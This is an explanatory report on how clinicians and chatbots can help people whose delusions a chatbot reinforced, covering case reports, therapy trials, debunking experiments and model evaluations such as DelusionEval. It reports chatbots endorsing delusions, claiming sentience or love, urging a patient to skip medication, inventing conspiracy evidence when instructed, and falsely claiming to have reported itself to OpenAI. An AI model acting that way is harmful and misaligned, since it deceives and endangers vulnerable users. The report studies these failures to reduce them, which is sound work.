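The user could also ask one new chat for the best case for the theory and another for the best case against it. If both answers are eloquent, the user can see that eloquence is not evidence that the theory is true. This might be more useful than a single verdict from Gemini, because someone who believes Gemini instead of ChatGPT is still relying on a chatbot to decide what is true.

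Brooks is only one case, and he was already looking for a way to test his theory. Someone who believes that powerful people are suppressing a discovery may conclude that those people control the second chatbot too. The method also suits some beliefs better than others. Brooks says that mathematical and scientific delusions can sometimes be proved wrong, whereas a spiritual belief gives a helper little to test. Testing a claim about software may not require a second chatbot. David ran Michael's code and found that it did nothing, and Michael could have repeated that test on his own computer.

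## How do clinicians treat delusions that a chatbot has reinforced?

Clinicians start with the person's safety and physical state and address the belief later. Some people in a belief spiral have barely slept for a week, and testing a belief only helps someone who is well enough to weigh the result.

### When it is an emergency

A clinician has to find out quickly whether the person may harm themselves or someone else, which means asking about suicidal thoughts, anyone the person believes is persecuting them, and what they plan to do next. A belief can also endanger someone who has no wish to die. Augustin and colleagues mention a user whose chatbot reportedly told him that he would not fall from a 19-story building if he truly believed he could fly. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who avoided drinking water because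 he feared it would dissolve coded messages.

Clinicians next consider sleep. In mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, people may sleep very little, talk fast, jump between ideas and take unusual risks. Lost sleep is a symptom of mania and can also help bring it on, so someone who stays up all night with a chatbot may already be ill, may be making themselves ill, or both. Drugs can produce a similar state. A clinician will ask about cannabis, psychedelics, cocaine and prescription drugs. Stimulants prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for example, can contribute to psychosis. A physical examination and blood tests help rule out other illnesses.

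It is an emergency if the person is suicidal or threatening someone, has stopped eating or drinking, seems confused, or has barely slept for several nights and is becoming agitated. A relative or an exit counselor can't rule out a drug reaction, prescribe medication or keep the person safe overnight. Exit counseling takes days of conversation, and someone in a severe manic state may be unable to follow a single conversation. In an emergency, a relative can help most by getting the person to a hospital and telling the staff what has been happening, including in the chats.

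### What to ask about the chatbot

Clinicians also have to work out which condition they are treating. Tong and colleagues think the reported cases probably include four: a psychotic illness with delusions about AI, a psychosis triggered by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, a mood disorder with delusions about AI, and overvalued ideas in someone who isn't psychotic. Someone with schizophrenia will probably need treatment even if they never use a chatbot again, whereas a person with an overvalued idea may need little more than sleep and a few good conversations.

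Hospital records show a similar mixture. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of more than 215,000 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 people in whom chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychosis. This appears to be the study in which 61 percent of the cases were first episodes. Eight people had an unspecified psychosis, seven had bipolar disorder, seven had schizophrenia and six had other diagnoses. Twenty-four had a documented history of outpatient treatment, so many may already have had a clinician who could have asked about chatbots.

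Dohnány and colleagues propose questions on seven subjects. The table pairs each with one way the answer could affect treatment.

| Subject | What to ask | How the answer could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | How often do you talk to it? | The chat may be taking the place of sleep |
| Personalization | Have you given it instructions, or details that it remembers? | A new chat may not clear the old story |
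| Relationship | Is it a tool, a companion or something else? Do you talk to friends and family less? | Losing it may feel like a bereavement |
| Symptoms | Do you tell it about unusual experiences, and how does it respond? | It may have offered its own diagnosis |
| Beliefs | Has it confirmed something that other people doubt? | The person may see it as an independent witness |
| Decisions | Have you acted on its advice? Has it told you to do anything? | The person may have stopped taking medication |
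| Dependence | Could you live without it? | A sudden ban may be hard to keep to |

Dohnány and colleagues offer these questions but did not test how well the answers identify people at risk. Whether someone answers honestly probably also depends on who is asking. The 19-year-old was guarded with his doctors, and his parents had noticed him becoming secretive. A peer-support worker he got on with very well established that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah.

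### Neither agreeing nor arguing

Most people, including therapists, want to contradict a delusion when they hear one. Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016), in *Resist the negation reflex*, suggest that therapists contradict delusions partly to defend their own belief in a stable reality. Contradiction provokes reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to decide for themselves. The patient then holds the belief more firmly, which gives the therapist more to contradict. This argument is theoretical, but the feedback loop it describes closely resembles the one between a user and a flattering chatbot, except that disagreement sustains it instead of agreement.

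Agreeing with the patient would repeat what the chatbot did. Daniel Freeman, a psychologist at Oxford, describes an alternative in *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety* (2026). A persecutory delusion is a false belief that other people intend to harm you. Freeman doesn't ask patients to accept that they are ill or that the belief is a delusion, only to acknowledge that they worry about being harmed. The therapist asks what the evidence is and stays open to the possibility that the fear is partly or completely correct.

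Suppose a man believes, as Allan Brooks did, that someone is watching his house. The therapist first explains that his fear is understandable, given how tense he feels whenever he looks outside. The therapist then points out that the fear keeps him from relaxing and has stopped him from going out. Next, the therapist suggests a modest alternative that concerns only the present, perhaps that it is safe enough now to walk to the local shop in daylight. Finally, the therapist describes what he would gain if that were true.

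They then test the alternative. The man predicts what will happen, walks to the shop without first checking the street for a van, and compares the result with his prediction. He has to skip the check because otherwise he could conclude that it had kept him safe. At each session, the therapist measures how strongly he believes that he is safe. The aim is to strengthen this belief until it outweighs the fear, without anyone having to prove the fear wrong.

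After a safe trip outside, some patients decide that their persecutors are just waiting for a better moment. Freeman calls such ideas "blocking beliefs" and has patients consider the pros and cons of acting on them. A chatbot could make this stage much harder. A patient could ask it that evening why nobody had followed him and get a new explanation, just as ChatGPT gave Brooks an explanation for why nobody was answering his warnings.

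### Feeling Safe and SlowMo

These therapies are forms of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which patients examine and test the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Earlier versions had only small effects on persecutory delusions (0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations), according to *A life more ordinary*, a study of patients' experiences. Two British teams tried to improve on this by targeting the processes they thought maintained the delusions.

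*Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach just described. Patients also chose from modules on sleep, worry, self-confidence, hearing voices and reasoning. The same psychologists gave the comparison group befriending, in which they acted as a good friend might and mostly talked about everyday subjects. *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (Garety, Ward and colleagues, 2021) tested eight sessions that use a web program and a phone app to help people notice when they are jumping to conclusions, slow down and consider other explanations.

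| | Feeling Safe | SlowMo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 130 | 361 |
| Comparison | Befriending | Usual care alone |
| Main measure | Conviction in the delusion, 0 to 100%, at 6 months | Paranoia score, 32 to 160, at 24 weeks |
| Therapy group | 87% before, 49% after | 105 before, 82 after |
| Comparison group | 86% before, 60% after | 106 before, 86 after |
| Adjusted difference | 10.7 points, statistically significant | 5.3 points, not significant (p = 0.06) |

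In the Feeling Safe trial, 51 percent of the therapy group and 35 percent of the befriending group ended treatment with less than 50 percent conviction in their delusions, which the researchers counted as recovery. That difference was not statistically significant. At 12 months, conviction in the therapy group was still about 50 percent. The difference in conviction between the groups was no longer significant, although the difference in the overall severity of the delusions was. SlowMo missed its main target, but it significantly reduced paranoia at 12 weeks, and interviewers who didn't know which treatment patients had received rated the SlowMo group's delusions as less severe at 12 and 24 weeks.

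Freeman and colleagues describe their effects as the largest ever seen for persistent delusions, which needs some qualification. They report an effect on conviction of 0.86 standard deviations, dividing the 10.7-point difference by the spread of scores before treatment. That spread was narrow (about 12 points) because only people with at least 60 percent conviction could enter the trial. By the end of treatment, the spread was about 32 points, and dividing by that gives:

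10.7 / 32 ≈ 0.33

This is close to the effect of the older therapies. But befriending is a demanding comparison, because patients who received it also improved a great deal. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the company. If company does help, that would be encouraging for people whose main companion has been a chatbot.

The Feeling Safe results also support Arnold and Vakhrusheva's advice not to argue. Only one of the 64 patients in the therapy group completed the reasoning module. Yet that group's average estimate of the chance that they were mistaken rose from 19 to 48 percent, compared with a rise from 20 to 37 percent after befriending. People can evidently become more doubtful about a delusion through therapy that mostly deals with worry, confidence and everyday activities such as going to the shop.

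### Would this help after a belief spiral?

Neither trial was about chatbots, and both finished treating patients before ChatGPT existed. The typical participant was in their early forties, out of work and living with schizophrenia. Feeling Safe required a delusion that had lasted at least three months and excluded people whose psychosis was part of a mood disorder. Both trials excluded people whose main diagnosis was a substance use disorder. Many people in a belief spiral are unlike these patients. Brooks, for example, would not have qualified for either trial because his episode was too short.

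Treatment may also depend on what the delusion is about. Both trials treated persecutory delusions, but many spirals involve grandiose ones. *Core beliefs in psychosis*, a review of earlier studies, finds that grandiose delusions are associated with less anxiety and depression and higher self-esteem than persecutory ones. A frightened patient has an obvious reason to accept help feeling safer, but a man who thinks he has transformed mathematics may not want to feel different. A therapist might have to begin with something else he wants, such as better sleep or a better relationship with his wife.

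Researchers are still developing these therapies. Freeman, Isham and colleagues (2025), in *A 6-month supported online program for the treatment of persecutory delusions*, describe an online version, Feeling Safer, that staff can support in less time than face-to-face therapy takes. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* sets out the plan for a randomized trial of it. Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, compared a therapy that focuses on emotions with a waiting list. This is an easier test than a comparison with befriending, because people on a waiting list get no extra company.

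No known trial has tested a treatment designed for delusions that a chatbot has reinforced, so clinicians have to adapt treatments developed for other patients and learn from individual cases.

### What medication does

British guidelines recommend both antipsychotic medication and CBT for psychosis. Antipsychotics can make delusions less intense and calm mania. In the Feeling Safe trial, 96 percent of patients had prescriptions for antipsychotics, so the trial measured the effect of adding therapy to medication, not of replacing medication with therapy. Doctors may also prescribe drugs for sleep or agitation, and stop a stimulant that could be making symptoms worse.

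It is less clear who needs an antipsychotic after a belief spiral. Someone who is sleeping normally and has started to doubt the belief may not need one. The San Francisco psychiatrists who published the first clinical case say future research should examine the need for medication.

A chatbot can also interfere with treatment directly. The 19-year-old was on daily tablets of paliperidone, an antipsychotic, but had improved little after six weeks. He had told the chatbot, Noah, about his worries, and it agreed that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. He may have skipped them often, which could explain why the drug seemed not to work.

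With his and his parents' agreement, his doctors switched him to injections, which became monthly after the first two doses. They told him they were concerned that the chatbot's advice had put his health at risk, but didn't debate whether it was right. They also held four weekly sessions on how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the memory feature, use chatbots only for short supervised tasks and join a group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months, his conviction weakened, and he began to complain that Noah had misled him.

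Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that they relied on general evidence for injections because none exists specifically for patients whose chatbots discourage medication. They also changed several things at once, so the injections may have caused most of the improvement, and the patient may have come to resent the chatbot's advice only because he was getting better.

### The woman who was looking for her brother

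The San Francisco case shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a relapse. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who was taking a stimulant for ADHD and an antidepressant. After missing 36 hours of sleep on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it also produced a list of his "digital footprints". As her conviction grew, it told her she wasn't crazy.

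She was in the hospital within hours, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, gradually reduced the antidepressant, and tried three antipsychotics, ending with cariprazine. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, and used it for therapy and for long conversations about a man she liked. Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep again while traveling by air. The delusions about her brother returned, and she now also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back into the hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days without persistent delusions. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work from then on.

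Augustin and colleagues describe the second episode as a relapse after the patient stopped antipsychotics and returned to the chatbot. That sequence is right, but their summary leaves out the stimulant, the antidepressant and the lost sleep. By then ChatGPT was also running on GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate, and Pierre and colleagues write that the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. They think this could mean that its role was more coincidental than causal. But they concluded from her chat logs that it had helped to form the delusions in the first episode.

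### The man who thought his brain was perfected

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties who had never had psychiatric treatment. At a recreational event, he took a large amount of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he talked at length to GPT-4o to make sense of the drug experience.

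In the transcript he later gave his doctors, the chatbot sensibly told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also told him he might be at "the frontier of human consciousness" and offered ideas for promoting his revelations. When he asked about mania, it treated the question as evidence that he was well, on the grounds that people with mania usually lack insight, whereas he was checking in and asking for care.

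His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department, where he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly because of the chatbot's advice. The hospital judged that he was at risk of accidentally harming himself or others and was too ill to decide about admission himself. It detained him under a law that allows up to 28 days for assessment and early treatment. On the ward, he agreed to take olanzapine and a sleeping drug and had sessions with a psychologist. Staff explained the limits of health advice from AI and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan.

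Within two weeks, he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He later spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private hospital, where he arrived in a milder manic state and again refused olanzapine. Doctors there judged him able to make that decision and stopped the drug. He continued to improve, and the psychosis did not return.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are a more likely cause than the chatbot. The case also can't show whether the chatbot ban helped, because the ban coincided with sleep, medication, time away from drugs and a stay on a quiet ward. The transcript does show that the chatbot was contradicting his doctors while they were trying to treat him.

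All three patients in the published cases recovered, at least for a time, but these cases can't show how often treatment works, because doctors choose which cases to write up and a patient who is still ill may be unable or unwilling to consent to publication.

### Limits, logs and advance statements

Shah and Morrin recognize that banning their patient from using a chatbot limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They argue that the ban was justified because he was too ill to make decisions about chatbot use and because staff kept it temporary and under review. At home, the ban continued with his consent. Consent also has practical value. *Implications of psychological reactance for clinical practice in psychiatry* (2025) points out that patients can experience treatment as a threat to their autonomy, especially when they feel coerced. A ban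 that feels coercive might make the chatbot more attractive, or seem to confirm that someone is trying to suppress a discovery.

The three patients ended up with different limits: a total ban during the illness, short supervised tasks, and use for work only. A total ban seems reasonable for someone who is acutely ill and asking a chatbot whether to take their medication, but it is hard to keep up for long if the person needs AI for their job.

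The chat log could be useful in treatment as well as assessment. Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 cases by the four roles a chatbot can play and found 18 amplifiers but no coauthors. They may have found no coauthors only because they were working from clinicians' notes. A note can record that a patient got worse while using ChatGPT, but only the log shows who proposed which part of the story.

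None of the three case reports describes a clinician reading the log with the patient as a form of therapy, though this would fit Freeman's methods. The patient could pick out the reply that convinced them most, look at what they had written just before it, and consider what else might explain the reply. The British patient did something similar on his own when he put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. It would be safer to wait until the patient is sleeping normally and has begun to doubt the belief, because rereading the most exciting passages could revive it. Clinicians who want a patient to delete the chat history should consider saving a copy first.

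These plans often include explaining how chatbots work, but that knowledge may not protect patients much. Pierre and colleagues recommend better AI literacy, although their own patient had worked with language models and understood them well. In a published reply, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, the psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla disagrees that literacy is the right remedy.

Official guidance seems to be lagging. In June 2026 Shah and Morrin were still suggesting that mental health services might want to develop guidance on using digital tools safely during acute illness. In October, Bergson and colleagues concluded that routine assessment of AI use appears warranted. Dohnány and colleagues would also like a central place for clinicians to report cases, modeled on the British system for reporting drug side effects.

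Morrin and other colleagues have proposed digital advance statements, which could cover chatbot use. In an advance statement, psychiatric patients record, while they are well, how they want to be treated if they become ill again. Both of the San Francisco patient's episodes followed lost sleep, so her statement might say that after two bad nights she will stop using ChatGPT, call her psychiatrist and let a relative hold her phone. She could also save an instruction telling the chatbot not to discuss contact with her brother. However, she could delete that instruction in a few seconds, and she would be most likely to do so when she was becoming ill.

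## Can the chatbot itself help a user out?

A chatbot could help people out of a spiral by default, rather than relying on an instruction the user has saved. Experiments since 2024 have found that a chatbot can weaken a false belief in a few minutes. It is much less clear whether this would work on someone who built the belief with a chatbot over several months.

### Eight minutes of counterevidence

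In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which had been given their reasons and told to talk them out of the belief. The others discussed an unrelated subject. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

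In the originally published figures, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. Belief among people in the first experiment had not significantly recovered after ten days or after two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Costello and colleagues corrected the data in September 2026, which cut the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The average reduction is still about 20 percent and lasts two months.

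To find out why this works, the same team ran two experiments with 2,193 people, removing possible causes one at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). The effect did not measurably shrink when they told participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them or presented the exchange as a debate. But when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction in belief fell from 10.9 points to 3.8. A single message tailored to the participant had about 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation. Facts mattered far more than a friendly manner, but the experiments could detect only large differences, so a friendly manner may still help a little.

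### The same method in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version was about as persuasive as this one in both directions. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

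One participant was 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99 percent sure. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and the figure fell to 10 percent.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the average increase in belief to 4.6 points, without significantly weakening its arguments against conspiracies. Belief still rose somewhat because a chatbot can mislead with selected facts, as in Chandra's model. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the instruction, and belief fell by 14 points, which shows that a company can build a chatbot that resists promoting false beliefs.

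### Volunteers and people in a spiral

These volunteers were in a very different position from someone months into a spiral. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 harm reports from users and people who knew them. Among the 64 reports that said how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. In 40.5 percent of all the reports, the person had lost insight, meaning they could not recognize the belief as a possible sign of illness.

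The belief probably also mattered more to them. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview, and the confidence interval nearly included zero. Someone who thinks he has to save the banks, as Allan Brooks did, would presumably belong in that group.

The method also needs counterevidence. If someone thinks NASA faked the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave, a chatbot can explain that a horizontal rod held it out. Nobody had published a rebuttal of chronoarithmics, but a chatbot could still check the mathematics or run the code. There is no similar test for someone's claim to be a chosen messenger. The most common delusional theme in the 185 reports was that the AI was conscious, and a chatbot responding to that claim would be giving evidence about itself.

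The chatbots in the debunking experiments also argued against the belief from their first reply. In a spiral, the conversation may already contain hundreds of chatbot replies endorsing the belief.

### Real histories, new chatbots

Jared Moore, Andrea Mock and colleagues tested how newer models respond in that situation. For *DelusionEval*, from August 2026, they cut the transcripts of 18 people into stretches of up to 20 messages. After each user message, they gave a model the stretch up to that point and had it write the next reply. They then replaced that reply with the original chatbot's before moving on to the user's next message.

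GPT-5.1 checked the new replies for 16 behaviors. Five are forms of sycophancy, such as attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. Four concern delusional content, including claims of sentience, and three concern the relationship, such as expressing romantic interest. The last four are facilitating or discouraging self-harm and violence. The researchers selected histories in which the original chatbot had clearly shown the behavior, so the results describe difficult cases and not ordinary chats. This table gives three of the measures for some of the 16 models:

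| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

All 16 models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but newer and larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o endorsed them about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. A chatbot can also avoid feeding a delusion and still give the user almost no help. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, looks fairly safe in the first two columns, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6 percent of its replies.

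A larger Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before replying, and often treated the conversation as fiction, which may help explain some of the failures. In one case, a user was planning to travel the world telling people about the AI. The model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive within the story. Its reply then called the user "my love" and described traveling the world together as the mission it was born for.

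Adding earlier messages made some behaviors worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, and in 41.1 percent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The second figure includes only conversations long enough to supply those messages, so differences between conversations may explain part of the rise. In a separate analysis that accounted for how often each behavior had already appeared in the history, every 100 additional messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and reduced discouragement of harm by about 4.

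As with Brooks's transcript, replaying a fixed history cannot show how the user would have responded to a different reply. The method also misses the benefit of a model stopping a spiral early, because the next turn follows the original flattery rather than the model's own reply.

In simulated benchmarks, the user can react to the chatbot, but the user is invented. The best known is Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, which scores chatbots on nine behaviors. *DelusionEval* reports that every model he tested reinforced delusions.

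### What companies report about later models

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the new version followed OpenAI's guidelines in 92 percent of test conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which were scored automatically. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. This matters for belief spirals because many of the messages in them look harmless on their own.

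Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing and related tests. Safety results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed compared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic again found that the system prompt helped.

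If the protection is in the system prompt, people who use the same model through another company's app may not get it. Researchers can also miss it, because they usually test models through the developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared that interface with the chat apps people use, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Memory can also make a difference, but DelusionEval did not test it.

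### Checking for delusions before replying

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot does better if it assesses the user before it replies. They created 30 characters based on 40 publicly reported cases. A language model played each character for 16 turns, in which the character became more distressed and eventually expressed thoughts of harming themselves or someone else. Each character had a delusional version and a version with the same distress but no delusion.

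Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 41 to 61 percent. These models usually recognized the user's distress when asked to rate it, but most were much less likely to act on it if the user was also delusional. In the most dangerous phase, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, directed users toward help in 37 percent of its replies when there was no delusion and in 8 percent when there was one.

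The researchers then tried seven changes on the open-weight models:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate the user's distress first | More referrals to help; less enabling of harm, but only without a delusion |
| Judge first whether the user is delusional | No significant reduction in confirming delusions |
| Write advice on how to reply | No significant change in referrals |
| Rate distress, then write advice | More referrals and less enabling of harm overall |
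| Judge whether the user is delusional, then write advice | More referrals, less enabling of harm, and the only significant reduction in confirming delusions |
| Summarize the conversation first | Fewer referrals; confirmed delusions somewhat more often |
| Add a standing safety instruction | More referrals; no significant reduction in confirming delusions |

Checking for distress failed in the conversations where it was most needed. Checking for delusion worked better when the model also wrote itself advice, but the check was unreliable. One model flagged 62 percent of the non-delusional messages as delusional, and another missed 80 percent of the delusional ones.

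The users were simulated, and the conversations diverged once the replies changed, so the experiment is better evidence about what chatbots write than about what would help a person.

### Between contradicting and agreeing

A chatbot that tries to calm a frightened user may validate the belief along with the fear. Kunst and colleagues explain that a chatbot adapts to the user's worldview to keep the conversation going, so some of the rapport may come from sharing the belief. Aquilina and colleagues found that when the open-weight models in their study validated a delusional user's feelings, 73 to 81 percent of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer referrals to help.

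Clinicians aim for what Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy, which means responding to the distress without endorsing the belief. If a man writes that a van is following him, a chatbot could say that this sounds frightening and that it has no evidence of surveillance, then ask when he last slept. A chatbot can avoid collusion and still lack empathy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely confirmed delusions, but it dismissed users' emotions more than GPT-5.5 did.

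Therapists' advice against flat contradiction seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where even an open debate changed people's minds. Both may be right if they apply to different people. Most of the volunteers were probably well enough to weigh evidence, as Brooks was when he consulted Gemini. A chatbot can't be sure whether a user is well enough to do that, so it makes sense to offer specific evidence without demanding that the user admit to being wrong.

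Gentle doubt may not be enough to weaken a belief. In a sample conversation from *AI Psychosis* (2026), a simulated user felt that an imagined café already existed somewhere. The chatbot suggested that repetition can make an idea feel more certain than it is. The score for delusional language stayed between 0.42 and 0.47, so the belief neither grew much nor faded. This is only one example, but it fits the finding that people need facts to change their minds.

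### Correcting earlier replies or declining to continue

A chatbot can correct its own earlier claims without attacking the user's judgment. The best evidence that this could work comes from the experiments in which chatbots promoted conspiracy theories. The researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and participants then had a new conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these participants had been unsure to begin with, and the correction came immediately after the false claims. A belief that a chatbot has supported for months may be much harder to reverse.

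The correction should also be specific enough for the user to check, which a general apology is not. If ChatGPT had told Brooks that his program had not broken any encryption and that the success message was invented, he could have asked a programmer to verify this. The correction must also be true, unlike ChatGPT's later claim that it had reported itself to OpenAI.

In DelusionEval, a classifier labeled only 5.4 percent of replies as refusals, and most of these were statements that the chatbot was unable to do something. Refusing to write the next letter to a security agency may prevent some harm, but it gives the user no reason to doubt the theory. GPT-5.2 simply refused to promote a conspiracy theory in about 16 percent of conversations and argued against it in 62.5 percent. The drop in belief isn't reported separately for these two responses, but the evidence on counterarguments suggests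 that a refusal should come with an explanation.

### Starting with a clean context

Two findings are reasons to move the discussion to a new conversation. Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot tended to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, and DelusionEval found that longer histories brought more delusional content.

A new conversation is free of the delusion only if nothing carries it over from the old one. In Aquilina's test, models that summarized the conversation before replying made fewer referrals to help, possibly because the summary repeated the delusion. A memory feature could do the same if it stores the delusion as a fact about the user. But erasing everything would also remove a warning that the user was suicidal last week. The best compromise may be to keep a note of the risk and leave out the delusion.

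Users can also undo a clean start. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, some people had rituals for bringing back a persona. If the company clears the context without asking, these users may work harder to restore it. A chatbot could instead suggest a new conversation and explain why its answers might differ there.

### Breaks, second opinions and referrals

A break may protect the user's sleep, but none of these experiments tested whether it weakens a belief. It might not if the user spends the break elaborating the theory or returns to the same conversation the next morning. The break would be more useful if the user also got an outside opinion and started a new conversation without the earlier context.

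Some indirect evidence supports getting a second opinion. One tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation, so a mathematician or a friend might need to answer only the user's main reason for believing. A chatbot could write a short, neutral description of the claim for the mathematician or friend, leaving out its earlier praise. This would be a better use of its writing ability than the warnings it drafted for Brooks.

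Referral matters most when the user is in danger. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore says chatbots have no way to slow a spiraling conversation or route an unstable person toward help. OpenAI can now alert a trusted contact about self-harm, which fills part of that gap, but most referrals are still just text. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the October update was meant to guide people toward real-world support. Researchers can test how often a chatbot recommends such help, but these tests don't measure how many people get it.

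### When the user is attached to the chatbot

Any of these measures could hurt someone who regards the chatbot as a friend or partner. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Some users with this kind of attachment grieved when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

A sudden change in the chatbot's manner could also strengthen the belief of someone in a spiral. A user who thinks the company is suppressing a conscious being may take a colder manner as proof. Withdrawal may also leave the user with nowhere to confide after they have drifted away from friends and family.

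Continuing the romance would prolong the harm, and some companion apps deliberately make it harder to leave. Moore and colleagues cite research that found such apps using emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation.

A chatbot can stop supporting a false claim and still engage with the user. One person in DelusionEval reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 replied as if the promise had come true. GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it did not have feelings in the human sense, but could respond in ways that fit the conversation. The second reply is honest and lets the user keep talking, although the test can't show how the user would have reacted.

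It therefore seems safer for a chatbot to immediately stop claiming to be conscious or to love the user, but to keep helping with ordinary tasks and encourage contact with other people. No experiment has compared this with a complete cutoff. If the user is suicidal, the chatbot should try to connect them with a person before it ends the conversation.
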